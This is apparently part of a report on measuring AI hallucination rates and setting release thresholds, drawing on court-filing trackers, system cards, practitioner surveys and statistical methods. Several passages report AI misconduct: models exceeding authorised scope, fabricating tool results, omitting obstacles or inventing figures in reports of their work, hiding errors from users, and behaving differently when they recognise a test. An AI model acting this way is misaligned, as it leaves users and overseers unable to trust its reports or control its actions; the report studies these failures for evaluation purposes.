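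According to UNC Law Library, the database listed 1,522 cases worldwide in late May 2026 and 1,058 American cases at the start of June. On 5 June, the legal research service Lexis had 889 American cases with warnings about such citations, and its competitor Westlaw had 797. The highest of these three American counts is about a third higher than the lowest.

By 23 November, the worldwide total had reached 2,334 cases, but the number of new cases seems to be falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

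Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The total was about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database then grew by 1,622 cases, but the quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390. Most of the other 232 must be older decisions that he found late, and the recent quarters probably have similar gaps. Lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully, or judges may be writing about the problem less often.

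In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) says he had expected technology to have largely solved the problem of AI hallucinations by now, but his list of confirmed, suspected and disputed British incidents reached 100 entries in October. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't establish which group makes more errors, because that would require knowing how often each group uses AI.

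The records are also a poor guide to which tools are safest. In October, Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers, and about four in five did not identify the tool. About 57 entries named ChatGPT, more than any other tool, but that may be because it has more users.

Court records probably understate the subtler errors, because an opposing lawyer can expose an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to discover that a filing misrepresents it. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented cases and 20% false quotations. On HalluHard's research questions, by contrast, models with search misused real sources far more often than they invented them.

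The records are much better evidence of consequences. Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction. In another count, 158 entries had a penalty or fee award above one dollar, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a lawyer who had to pay over $55,000 for the time opposing counsel spent on the fabrications.

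The size of a sanction doesn't directly measure the harm, because judges also consider how the lawyer behaves afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

### Why the laboratory and court figures differ

UIC Law Library counts more than 220 federal cases involving hallucinations in the first quarter of 2026. American federal district courts receive very roughly 75,000 new civil cases a quarter, so there were about three known incidents per 1,000 new cases. This ratio is crude, since some of the 220 may be appeals or older cases, but it is far below the 17% to 33% hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues measured.

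Magesh and colleagues divided bad answers by questions asked, whereas the court figure is known incidents divided by all new cases, including those in which nobody used AI. A filing may also draw on dozens of AI answers, and its author may correct the errors before submitting it. Two sets of hypothetical numbers show how much the court figure can leave out.

| Per 1,000 court cases | First scenario | Second scenario |
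|---|---|---|
| Someone drafts a filing with AI | 300 | 100 |
| The draft contains a hallucinated authority | 60 | 6 |
| The error remains after checking | 12 | 6 |
| The court notices it and writes about it | 3 | 3 |

In the first scenario, 20% of AI drafts contain a hallucinated authority, and users catch four out of five of those drafts. In the second, 6% do, and users catch none. Both scenarios produce three known incidents, although the first tool is more than three times as likely to produce a bad draft. If its users stopped checking, the number of bad filings would rise from 12 to 60.

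A company can estimate its error rate better than outsiders can because its logs show how many answers the system gave, and some developers publish rates based on their logs. Suppose a retailer's assistant gives 50,000 answers in a month and 12 customers complain about false ones. The retailer checks a random sample of 1,000 answers and finds that ten, or 1%, are false. That suggests about 500 false answers in the month, of which customers reported only about one in 40.

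### Invented references in scientific papers

References in scientific papers are easier to count because a program can look up each one. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) covers a preprint that gathers large-scale evidence of hallucination from nonexistent citations. The number of references is known, but a nonexistent one doesn't show which model produced it or whether a person made it up.

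UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a *Nature* report on an analysis that repeated old prompts on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. In these tests, new models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. However, Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, warned that fabricated references in published papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

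The number of invented references can rise even as their share of all references falls. If the share falls from 20% to 5% while use grows tenfold, the number rises to two and a half times its earlier level.

The retest was not peer reviewed. It may also make new models look better than they are, because it used prompts from published work, which developers could have seen and corrected for. As recently as February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 without search often failed HalluHard's check that a cited source exists. A tester who wants to know whether a model invents references should therefore write new questions.

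### Who bears the loss

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a dispute much like one the retailer might face. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

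Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The link to the correct policy did not change the ruling, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

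The decision doesn't bind other courts, and one dispute can't show how often the chatbot was wrong. But it gives the retailer a reason to consider the cost of honouring false answers when deciding on release. In the court filings, judges usually penalise the person who submitted the hallucination, not the company that made the tool. Either the provider or the user can therefore bear the loss, depending on who presented the output as reliable.

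### Turning errors in use into test cases

Errors from live use can supply test questions that the test writers did not anticipate. Alongside their audit, the EBU and BBC published a toolkit that sorts errors into named types, including unverifiable claims about sources, refusals to answer legitimate questions, and answers that change inappropriately with the wording of a prompt. The retailer could keep a similar list, with a separate type for outdated policies.

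Suppose a customer complains that the assistant promised 30 days to return a coat. The retailer should save the question, the retrieved passages, the answer, the date, and the versions of the model and prompt. These records may show that the search component found an old return policy. If it found the current one, the model probably misread it, and deleting old documents won't help.

An employee should then write the correct answer and the date from which it applies. If the policy changes again, the reference answer must be updated, or outdated answers will pass the test. The retailer should also add related questions, such as the same request in different words or questions about other policies that changed recently. Full Fact's findings suggest adding questions about rules that differ between countries and figures that the assistant has to calculate. The tester should ask each question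 several times.

The retailer should report results on these cases separately from those on ordinary customer questions because, like other deliberately hard cases, they would distort the rate for ordinary questions. Developers will also use the saved errors to improve the assistant, so the retailer needs new questions of the same types that the developers haven't seen to find out whether a correction works more widely.

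## Surveys and published documents: how release decisions are taken now

A retailer that has measured its assistant's hallucination rate still has to decide whether the rate is low enough to release it. Companies seldom disclose how they decide this, so the evidence comes from surveys of practitioners, the test reports that AI companies publish with new models, and official rules and guidance.

### What practitioners report

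Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They began with large technology companies in their professional network and widened the search from there. They recruited survey respondents through industry events, an online course and social media. Of the 306 responses, 86 described agents in production or on trial with users.

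| Practice | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| A judge model checks them | 52% | 31 survey respondents |
| Fixed rules check them | 42% | 31 survey respondents |
| The team has no benchmark set of its own or anyone else's | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |

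In their summary, Pan and colleagues write that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". The survey doesn't show which method was primary, because respondents could tick several and did not rank them. Every question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 answered this one. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%. The figure also includes both people who check outputs while testing a version and people who approve an agent's suggestions in daily use, which is not a release test.

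The 15 teams without a benchmark set relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different groups of users receive different versions. These methods expose users to errors before the team finds them. The other five teams built their own benchmark sets, and four of those teams used existing material such as logs and support tickets. Every interviewed team that used a judge model also used human reviewers. In two of these teams, the judge model sent low-confidence answers to experts, and people checked a random sample of the rest.

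Human review can be inaccurate too. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares ways of judging whether a business agent has completed its task. For one agent, human reviewers alone were right in 67.9% of cases, a judge model alone in 75.6%, and the two together in 82.1%. The published percentages for this agent are consistent with a sample of 78 cases, which would mean the combined method was right in only five more cases than the judge model alone.

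*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study, describes a similar reliance on people. Practitioners wanted automated tests but mostly used developers' intuition, users' feedback and experts' opinions. LangChain's 2024 survey was larger, with 1,300 professionals, but the company sells tools for testing agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Pan and colleagues are mostly academics, though two work at IBM, which also sells AI evaluation software.

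The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often dealt with unreliable agents by restricting what the agents could do. One agent could write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system. Some teams kept an old model running because a newer one had broken their agent. A team can make release decisions like these without measuring a hallucination rate. None of the study's 13 numbered findings covers whether teams set a limit before testing.

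### Hallucination results in system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about one page long and contains one evaluation, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". The card for two smaller models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section with the same title.

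Flagged cases come from real use, but they can't show how often a model errs in ordinary conversations. They may also favour a newer model. If users flagged the answers of an earlier model, the set consists of questions that model got wrong at least once. A new model that was no better overall would still tend to get some of them right.

OpenAI has also reported rates on more ordinary prompts. For GPT-5.2, it used thousands of prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT conversations and a judge model with web access. The figures below come second-hand from the news site Aigazine.

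| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes the improvement as 30 to 40%. Errors fell by about 47% counted by claim and 34% counted by response compared with GPT-5.1, and by 27% and 21% compared with GPT-5. If these figures are right, GPT-5.1 made more factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.

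A later release shows more clearly that a model can be released despite a worse result. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), OpenAI's report shows higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six measures. The rates were still lower than those of the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The update would therefore have failed a rule against doing worse than the previous version, but passed one that used the August model as the baseline. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied either rule, and they can't easily judge the size of the change because OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart.

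Some cards also cover fabrication by agents. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested behaviour on prompts resembling its users' traffic. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that the model fabricated tool results and presented partial answers as complete much less often than before, but gave overconfident answers more often. OpenAI suspected that false alarms by its checker explained some of the worse results, and planned to investigate. Thezvi argues that a company without time to investigate should assume the worst. This rule is sensible for release decisions, because a company could otherwise dismiss any bad result as a checker's mistake.

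In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at the highest reasoning setting in use and safety evaluations at the lowest, because most usage resembles the lowest setting. A buyer who compares a factuality score with a capability score may therefore be comparing results from different reasoning settings.

The cards do contain thresholds for risks other than hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has them for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both open with similar assessments of weapons and AI research. A model that crosses such a threshold can still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stronger safeguards although it had reached the company's highest cybersecurity level, "Critical".

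The same announcements describe hallucination as something that has improved. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest* reports that the version of GPT-6.2 for everyday chat hallucinates much less, but it gives release thresholds only for the three categories above. Google makes a similar claim for Gemini 4 Carbon, based on tests it has not published.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

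In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that internal tests had found two problems. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done.

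The reported failures involved deception and exceeding authorised scope, not hallucination rates. So the case is evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but not that a company has withheld a model for giving too many wrong answers.

An agent that reports work it never did has hallucinated, as this report defines the term, whether or not it was trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI's system cards cover this behaviour in a separate section on deceptive interactions with users, with tests such as giving the model a broken search tool. A buyer who reads only the section on hallucinations will miss the results that matter most for an agent.

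The model had also become less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push past obstacles. A release rule based only on completed tasks might have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra over its predecessor.

Public reports lack the details another company would need to copy the decision. The new model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the *Journal* did not name them. The reports give no scores or limit. Other pressures may have contributed to the decision. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI was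 investigating security incidents at the time and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to bar new products without outside safety standards.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. OpenAI had shelved one model partly because of how it reported its work, then released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a related way. The second problem may have been milder, since leaving out an obstacle is different from inventing an action, but outsiders can't check this without the scores and the limit.

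### What official texts ask for

None of the main official texts on AI testing sets a maximum hallucination rate. The *Generative AI Profile* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to describing a release gate. The profile, which calls confidently stated false content "confabulation", recommends that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and use them in "go/no-go" decisions on deployment. It also recommends checking the sources that a system cites, and warns against drawing conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. These recommendations are voluntary, and each organisation sets its own thresholds.

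NIST's newer guidance is about measurement. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. A companion report, AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty. NIST estimates how accurate a language model would be on a wider range of questions like those in a benchmark. Its statistical method allows for some questions being harder than others, and NIST demonstrates it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The retailer has the same problem, because its 1,000 test questions stand in for all the questions customers might ask.

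NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, which avoids contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that process images as well as text. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations in July. The document doesn't cover testing agents or interpreting results, so a retailer could follow it closely and still not know whether to release its refund agent.

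The EU AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not define "appropriate" with a number, so the provider has to justify its own. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a recent amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An assistant that answers questions about returns would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool that ranks job applicants would.

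Medical regulation is more concrete. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device get certain later changes approved in advance, instead of applying again for each one. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the maker submits a plan that describes the changes, the test data, the statistical methods and the acceptance criteria. The criteria act as a release gate, because if a changed version fails them, the maker records the failure and does not put the change into use. The maker proposes the criteria, but the FDA reviews them before any test takes place, which makes it hard to relax them after a disappointing result. The guidance covers only medical devices, so most chatbots and business agents fall outside it.

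### What self-reports can prove

A company's account of its own tests is good evidence that it ran them, especially when the result is unflattering. OpenAI, for example, had little reason to invent an increase in GPT-6 Luna's errors. A favourable result proves less, because the company chose the cases, the checker and the comparison model, and decided which figures to publish. Selection can also skew surveys. Pan and colleagues expect that their respondents came disproportionately from their own networks, and warn against reading the survey's percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

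Even an honest report covers only what the company thought to test. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarises a post of 3 December in which OpenAI acknowledges that fixed tests cover known risks in selected settings, and that models can recognise a test and adapt to it. How recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is hard to predict. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned more about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. OpenAI recommends combining fixed tests with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for failures, though the agents' searches can't show how common the failures are.

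The same limit applies to incident disclosures. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes one system that made up figures it needed but couldn't find, and another that wrote itself notes about hiding errors from users. The six incidents show that such behaviour occurs, but its rate can't be calculated without the number of runs. OpenAI said that decisions about how AI advances must rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves".

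Little published material on hallucination meets that standard yet. A retailer choosing a model can ask the provider for the missing information: the prompts or a sample of them; the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions; the checker's sensitivity and specificity; and any limit the provider set before testing. If the provider won't share these, the retailer should base its release decision on its own tests or an independent audit.

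## Turning a measured rate into a release rule

No regulator sets a maximum hallucination rate for the retailer's policy assistant, so the retailer has to choose one. Some companies base such limits on earlier results. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing assistant that went through 38 test runs. The gate required at least 80% of test cases to succeed, which Maiorano set below the 92% to 95% reached in early runs to leave a safety margin. It caught serious failures, rejecting two versions that cited too little evidence, but a version that failed one case in five could still have passed. A limit set this way reflects what the system usually achieves rather than how many errors its users can tolerate.

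### From costs to a limit

The retailer can instead compare the assistant with the employees who would otherwise answer the questions. Suppose an employee's answer costs £1.30 and the assistant's costs 10p. Employees give false answers 0.5% of the time, and a false answer costs £80 on average in refunds, complaints and lost custom. (These figures are invented.) The assistant and the employees cost the same when

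assistant's error rate = employees' error rate + saving per answer / cost of a false answer

= 0.005 + £1.20/£80 = 2%

At an error rate of 1%, the assistant saves 80p per answer, or £40,000 a month on 50,000 answers. At 4%, it loses £80,000 a month.

The 2% limit doesn't depend on the number of answers, but a large number can justify a stricter limit. At 2%, the assistant would mislead 1,000 customers a month. If the complaints team can put right only 500 cases a month, the limit should be 1%. A large number of answers also makes testing worthwhile. If having a person check an answer costs £2, checking 1,000 costs £2,000, which is small compared with the monthly gain or loss.

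An average cost of £80 makes little sense for some errors, such as revealing another customer's address or saying that a recalled heater is safe. The retailer should list these as prohibited errors, any one of which blocks release. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, makes the same distinction. In its invented example, a new prompt raises the share of passed cases from 91% to 93.5%, but the new version fails because the agent approves three product reviews that contain personal data. Maiorano's gate required only 95% of safety tests to pass, so a version could have passed with one safety failure in 20.

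No test can prove that a prohibited error never happens. If none appears in 1,000 answers, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 150 errors a month at 50,000 answers a month. Where possible, ordinary software should rule out the error. For example, an assistant without access to customer records can't reveal an address from them.

### Correcting the count for the checker's errors

The next step is to estimate the assistant's actual error rate. In the opening example, a checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 8% of answers, although the true rate was 4% and only 40% of the flags were correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction formula used there from the two sources of flags, real hallucinations and false alarms:

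flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The corrected rate of 4% depends heavily on the checker's specificity. If the specificity were 93% instead of 95%, the same 8% flag rate would imply a true rate of 1.4%, and the assistant would appear to meet the limit. The retailer therefore needs an interval that allows for uncertainty about the checker as well as the assistant.

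Suppose people label 1,000 answers and find 40 hallucinations, and the checker labels the same answers and another 10,000. The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend then gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 6% for the true rate. The human labels alone give 4%, with a margin of about 1.2 points. The correction makes the estimate less precise here, mainly because the checker's specificity is uncertain.

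Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a safer way to combine the two kinds of label. A later version starts with the human verdicts and uses the checker only to adjust them:

estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (flagged rate in the other answers − flagged rate in the human-labelled answers)

Suppose the checker flags 8% of the human-labelled answers but 9% of the others. The human-labelled sample probably contained slightly too few hallucinations, so the estimate should rise. The weight λ depends on how closely the checker's labels follow the human ones. The best λ for this checker is about 0.36, which raises the estimate from 4% to about 4.4%.

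A biased checker doesn't bias the method's estimate, provided the answers people label are chosen at random. The checker should then flag about the same share of labeled and unlabeled answers, so the adjustment averages out to zero. A poor checker does make the method less useful.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

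effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

*n* is the number of human-labelled answers, *N* is the number of all answers, and ρ is the correlation between the checker's labels and the human ones. For the retailer's checker, ρ² is about 0.29, so 1,000 human labels combined with the checker's labels give the same precision as about 1,360 human labels alone, and the margin shrinks from 1.2 to 1.0 points. If the checker's specificity were 99%, the same 1,000 labels would be equivalent to about 2,200. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge model whose ρ² is below 0.2.

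The human-labelled answers must be a random sample, because the basic formula does not apply if reviewers choose answers that look suspicious. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work of this kind assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance. The retailer should also tune the checker on separate answers, just as it does when choosing a cut-off. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels, but 30 is far too few for this decision, because at a 4% hallucination rate they would include only about one hallucination.

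Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the correction to set a pass mark. Their test assumes the system's failure rate is at or above the limit until the evidence shows otherwise. At the 2% limit, the retailer's checker would flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 6.5%, of answers. After allowing for chance, the assistant passes only if the checker flags fewer than about 5.3%. This checker would flag 5% of answers even from a perfect assistant, so an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only about a quarter of the time, compared with 79% if the retailer used only the 1,000 human verdicts.

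The checker is more useful for finding rare, serious errors. If one answer in 2,000 contains a prohibited error, 1,000 human-labelled answers have only a 39% chance of including at least one. Another 10,000 answers would include about five. The checker would flag roughly 800 of those 10,000 for people to read, including about four of the five with the error, if its sensitivity is also 80% for this kind of error.

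### How many failures a test can allow

For the main limit, people should label every answer in the qualification set, the cases that the retailer keeps aside and uses only once. An answer fails if it contains at least one hallucination. Even if every label is correct, a good result may be partly due to luck.

The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this. It is the true rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. For no failures in 300 answers, the bound *U* satisfies

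(1 − U)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives about 1%.

| Failures in 300 answers | Measured rate | True rate is below, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

A measured rate of 1% therefore doesn't show that the assistant meets a 2% limit. With 300 answers, only zero or one failure does.

Two common alternatives can mislead in small tests. The Wald interval, the usual textbook formula, shows no uncertainty when there are no failures, as *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) points out. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test results many times, were usually too narrow in Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 cases.

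### False passes, false blocks and repeated attempts

A release rule can approve a bad system or block a good one. The table shows how often an assistant would pass each of four possible rules, depending on its true failure rate.

| Rule | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 failures in 300 | 93% | 65% | 15% |
| At most 1 failure in 300 | 56% | 20% | 2% |
| At most 12 failures in 1,000 | over 99% | 79% | 4% |
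| At most 29 failures in 2,000 | over 99% | 98% | 4% |

A rule that allows at most 3 failures in 300 blocks an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% about 35% of the time and passes one with a rate of 2% about 15% of the time. A limit of one failure almost never passes the 2% assistant, but it blocks the 1% assistant 80% of the time. Each wrong block costs the retailer £40,000 for each month of delay. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the retailer needs a larger test.

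More elaborate statistics can't make up for a small test. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) simulated a gate that estimates the probability that a new version is worse than the old one. With 20 to 200 test cases, the stricter of its two settings let through 22% to 35% of versions whose success rate had fallen by five percentage points, while a simple comparison of pass rates let through 29% to 42%. The stricter setting also blocked or sent to review 24% to 49% of versions whose quality had not changed.

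These figures assume one attempt. If a team keeps testing versions with a true rate of 2% against "at most 3 in 300", using new questions each time, the chance that at least one passes within five attempts is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

The team may honestly believe that its fifth version is better. The retailer should therefore record every attempt, including those the team abandons. It can also plan for several attempts from the start. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5% over five attempts, the chance on each attempt can be at most 1%. With 1,000 answers, that means allowing nine failures instead of 12. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would then pass each attempt only 46% of the time.

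### Comparing a new version with the old one

When the retailer updates the assistant, it also needs to know whether the new version is worse. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 questions, and the old one fails on 20 and the new one on 12. If each version had answered a separate sample of questions, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.15).

But both versions failed on the same 11 questions. Only the old version failed on another nine, and only the new version failed on one. McNemar's test uses just these ten disagreements. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. The paired test provides much stronger evidence of improvement from the same answers. Zeloni and colleagues treat the two runs as independent in their gate, even when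 the runs share cases, and accept this as a cautious simplification.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an update is safe. If the ten disagreements had split five to five, the measured difference would be zero, but the new version could still be about 0.6 points worse. The retailer should decide in advance how much worse it would accept and check whether the interval for the difference stays within that limit.

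A checker can also make two equally good versions look different. Suppose the new version writes longer answers, and the checker's specificity falls from 95% to 93%. If both versions have a true rate of 4%, correcting the new version's result with the old specificity gives 6.6%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In such cases, using the same correction for both models can reverse the comparison while making the result look certain. People should therefore label a sample of answers from each version.

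This is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time.

### Related cases, small groups and ageing tests

The bounds above assume that failures are independent. Suppose the 300 answers come from 60 conversations, with five answers in each. If the correlation between errors in a conversation is 0.5, the answers provide only as much information as

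300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100

independent ones. No failures would then support "below about 3%" instead of "below about 1%". The simplest solution is to run whole conversations but grade one randomly chosen answer from each.

If the retailer grades every answer, it can calculate the interval by resampling whole conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same method when comparing reviews of 82 scientific papers, resampling whole papers 10,000 times and varying the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. Resampling can't provide a bound when people have found no failures, because every resample will also contain none.

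An overall result can hide a problem with one kind of question. If only 30 of the 300 answers concern returns from abroad and none fails, the true failure rate for that topic could still be 9.5%. The retailer could add questions about the topic, but should then weight the results by how often customers ask about it. Suppose the assistant fails on 4% of questions about returns from abroad and 1% of the rest. If the topic makes up half the test but only a tenth of customers' questions, the unweighted test average is 2.5%, while the failure rate in use is 1.3%.

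Setting separate limits for many topics also raises the chance of blocking a good assistant. If each of ten limits wrongly blocks a good assistant 5% of the time, and the results are independent, at least one will block it about 40% of the time. The retailer should therefore set separate limits only for topics where errors are especially serious.

A test also becomes less useful with age. Policies change, customers ask about new products, and developers learn which questions are on the test. Maiorano's question bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and the success rate fell as the questions became harder. To tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse assistant, the retailer should run the old and new versions of the assistant on the same updated questions.

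Developers can tune an assistant to pass a test without improving it for customers. They may do this unintentionally, by reading a failed question and adding a sentence to the prompt to fix that failure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore restricts access to part of the test. If developers inspect one of the restricted cases to investigate a change, it moves to the ordinary test set and a new case replaces it. An automated tool that improves the assistant is not allowed to change the criteria for judging it.

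### Abstentions and omissions

An assistant that refuses every question will meet any limit on false answers. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* distinguishes appropriate abstentions, when the agent lacks the evidence or authority to answer, from avoidable ones, when it has both. It sets a limit on avoidable abstentions and suggests taking human reviewers' capacity into account.

The retailer can set this limit in the same way. If its staff can take over one question in five, the assistant should give a correct and complete answer to at least 80% of the questions its documents cover. Both avoidable abstentions and omissions lower this share.

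Some omissions are as harmful as false statements. "Yes, you can return the coat" is true, but a customer who doesn't hear about the 14-day limit may lose the refund. The retailer should list the essential facts for each question and count an answer as a failure if it leaves one out. The retailer should still report omissions separately from false statements, so that readers can calculate the hallucination rate.

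### The case against numerical gates

A precise limit may rest on rough guesses, so the retailer should compare the assistant's rate with the limits for several plausible costs. The limit is 3.5% if a false answer costs £40, 2% if it costs £80 and 1.25% if it costs £160. An assistant with a true rate of 5% fails in all three cases, so the retailer doesn't need to settle the exact cost. If the decision changes within the plausible range, the retailer can use the strictest limit or find out more about the cost.

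A test also can't measure situations that nobody thought to include. A freeCodeCamp handbook describes a legal research tool whose answers agreed closely with the documents it retrieved. Its dashboard showed no problem, but some answers were wrong because the search component had missed documents that the questions required. The developers had not measured whether the search found everything relevant. Similarly, *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* warns that its bound applies to tasks generated the way its benchmark generates them and is not a failure rate in deployment.

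This is a good reason to restrict the release even after a passing result, but not to stop measuring. A manager who approves the assistant after reading some impressive answers knows no more about untested situations and has no limit to check the decision against. The retailer can let the assistant answer only questions on tested topics, send other questions to employees, and start with a small share of customers.

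### The retailer's rule

Before testing, the retailer freezes the model, the prompt, the search component and the grading instructions. It replays recent customer conversations that the developers haven't seen until it has 1,000 answers, one from each conversation. People label every answer, and a second person checks each failure and a random sample of the rest. Without this check, reviewers who wrongly fail 1% of sound answers would add about ten failures, enough to block a good assistant. The retailer also tests each high-cost topic, such as returns from abroad, with another 300 questions. It then applies this rule:

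| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Withhold | Any prohibited error, more than 20 failures in 1,000 answers, or more than 28 in 2,000 |
| Collect more data | 11 to 20 failures in 1,000 answers and no prohibited error; label another 1,000, once only |
| Restrict | At most 10 failures in 1,000 answers or, after the extension, 28 in 2,000, but more than one failure in a high-cost topic or too few complete answers |
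| Release | The same limits on failures, with every other requirement met |

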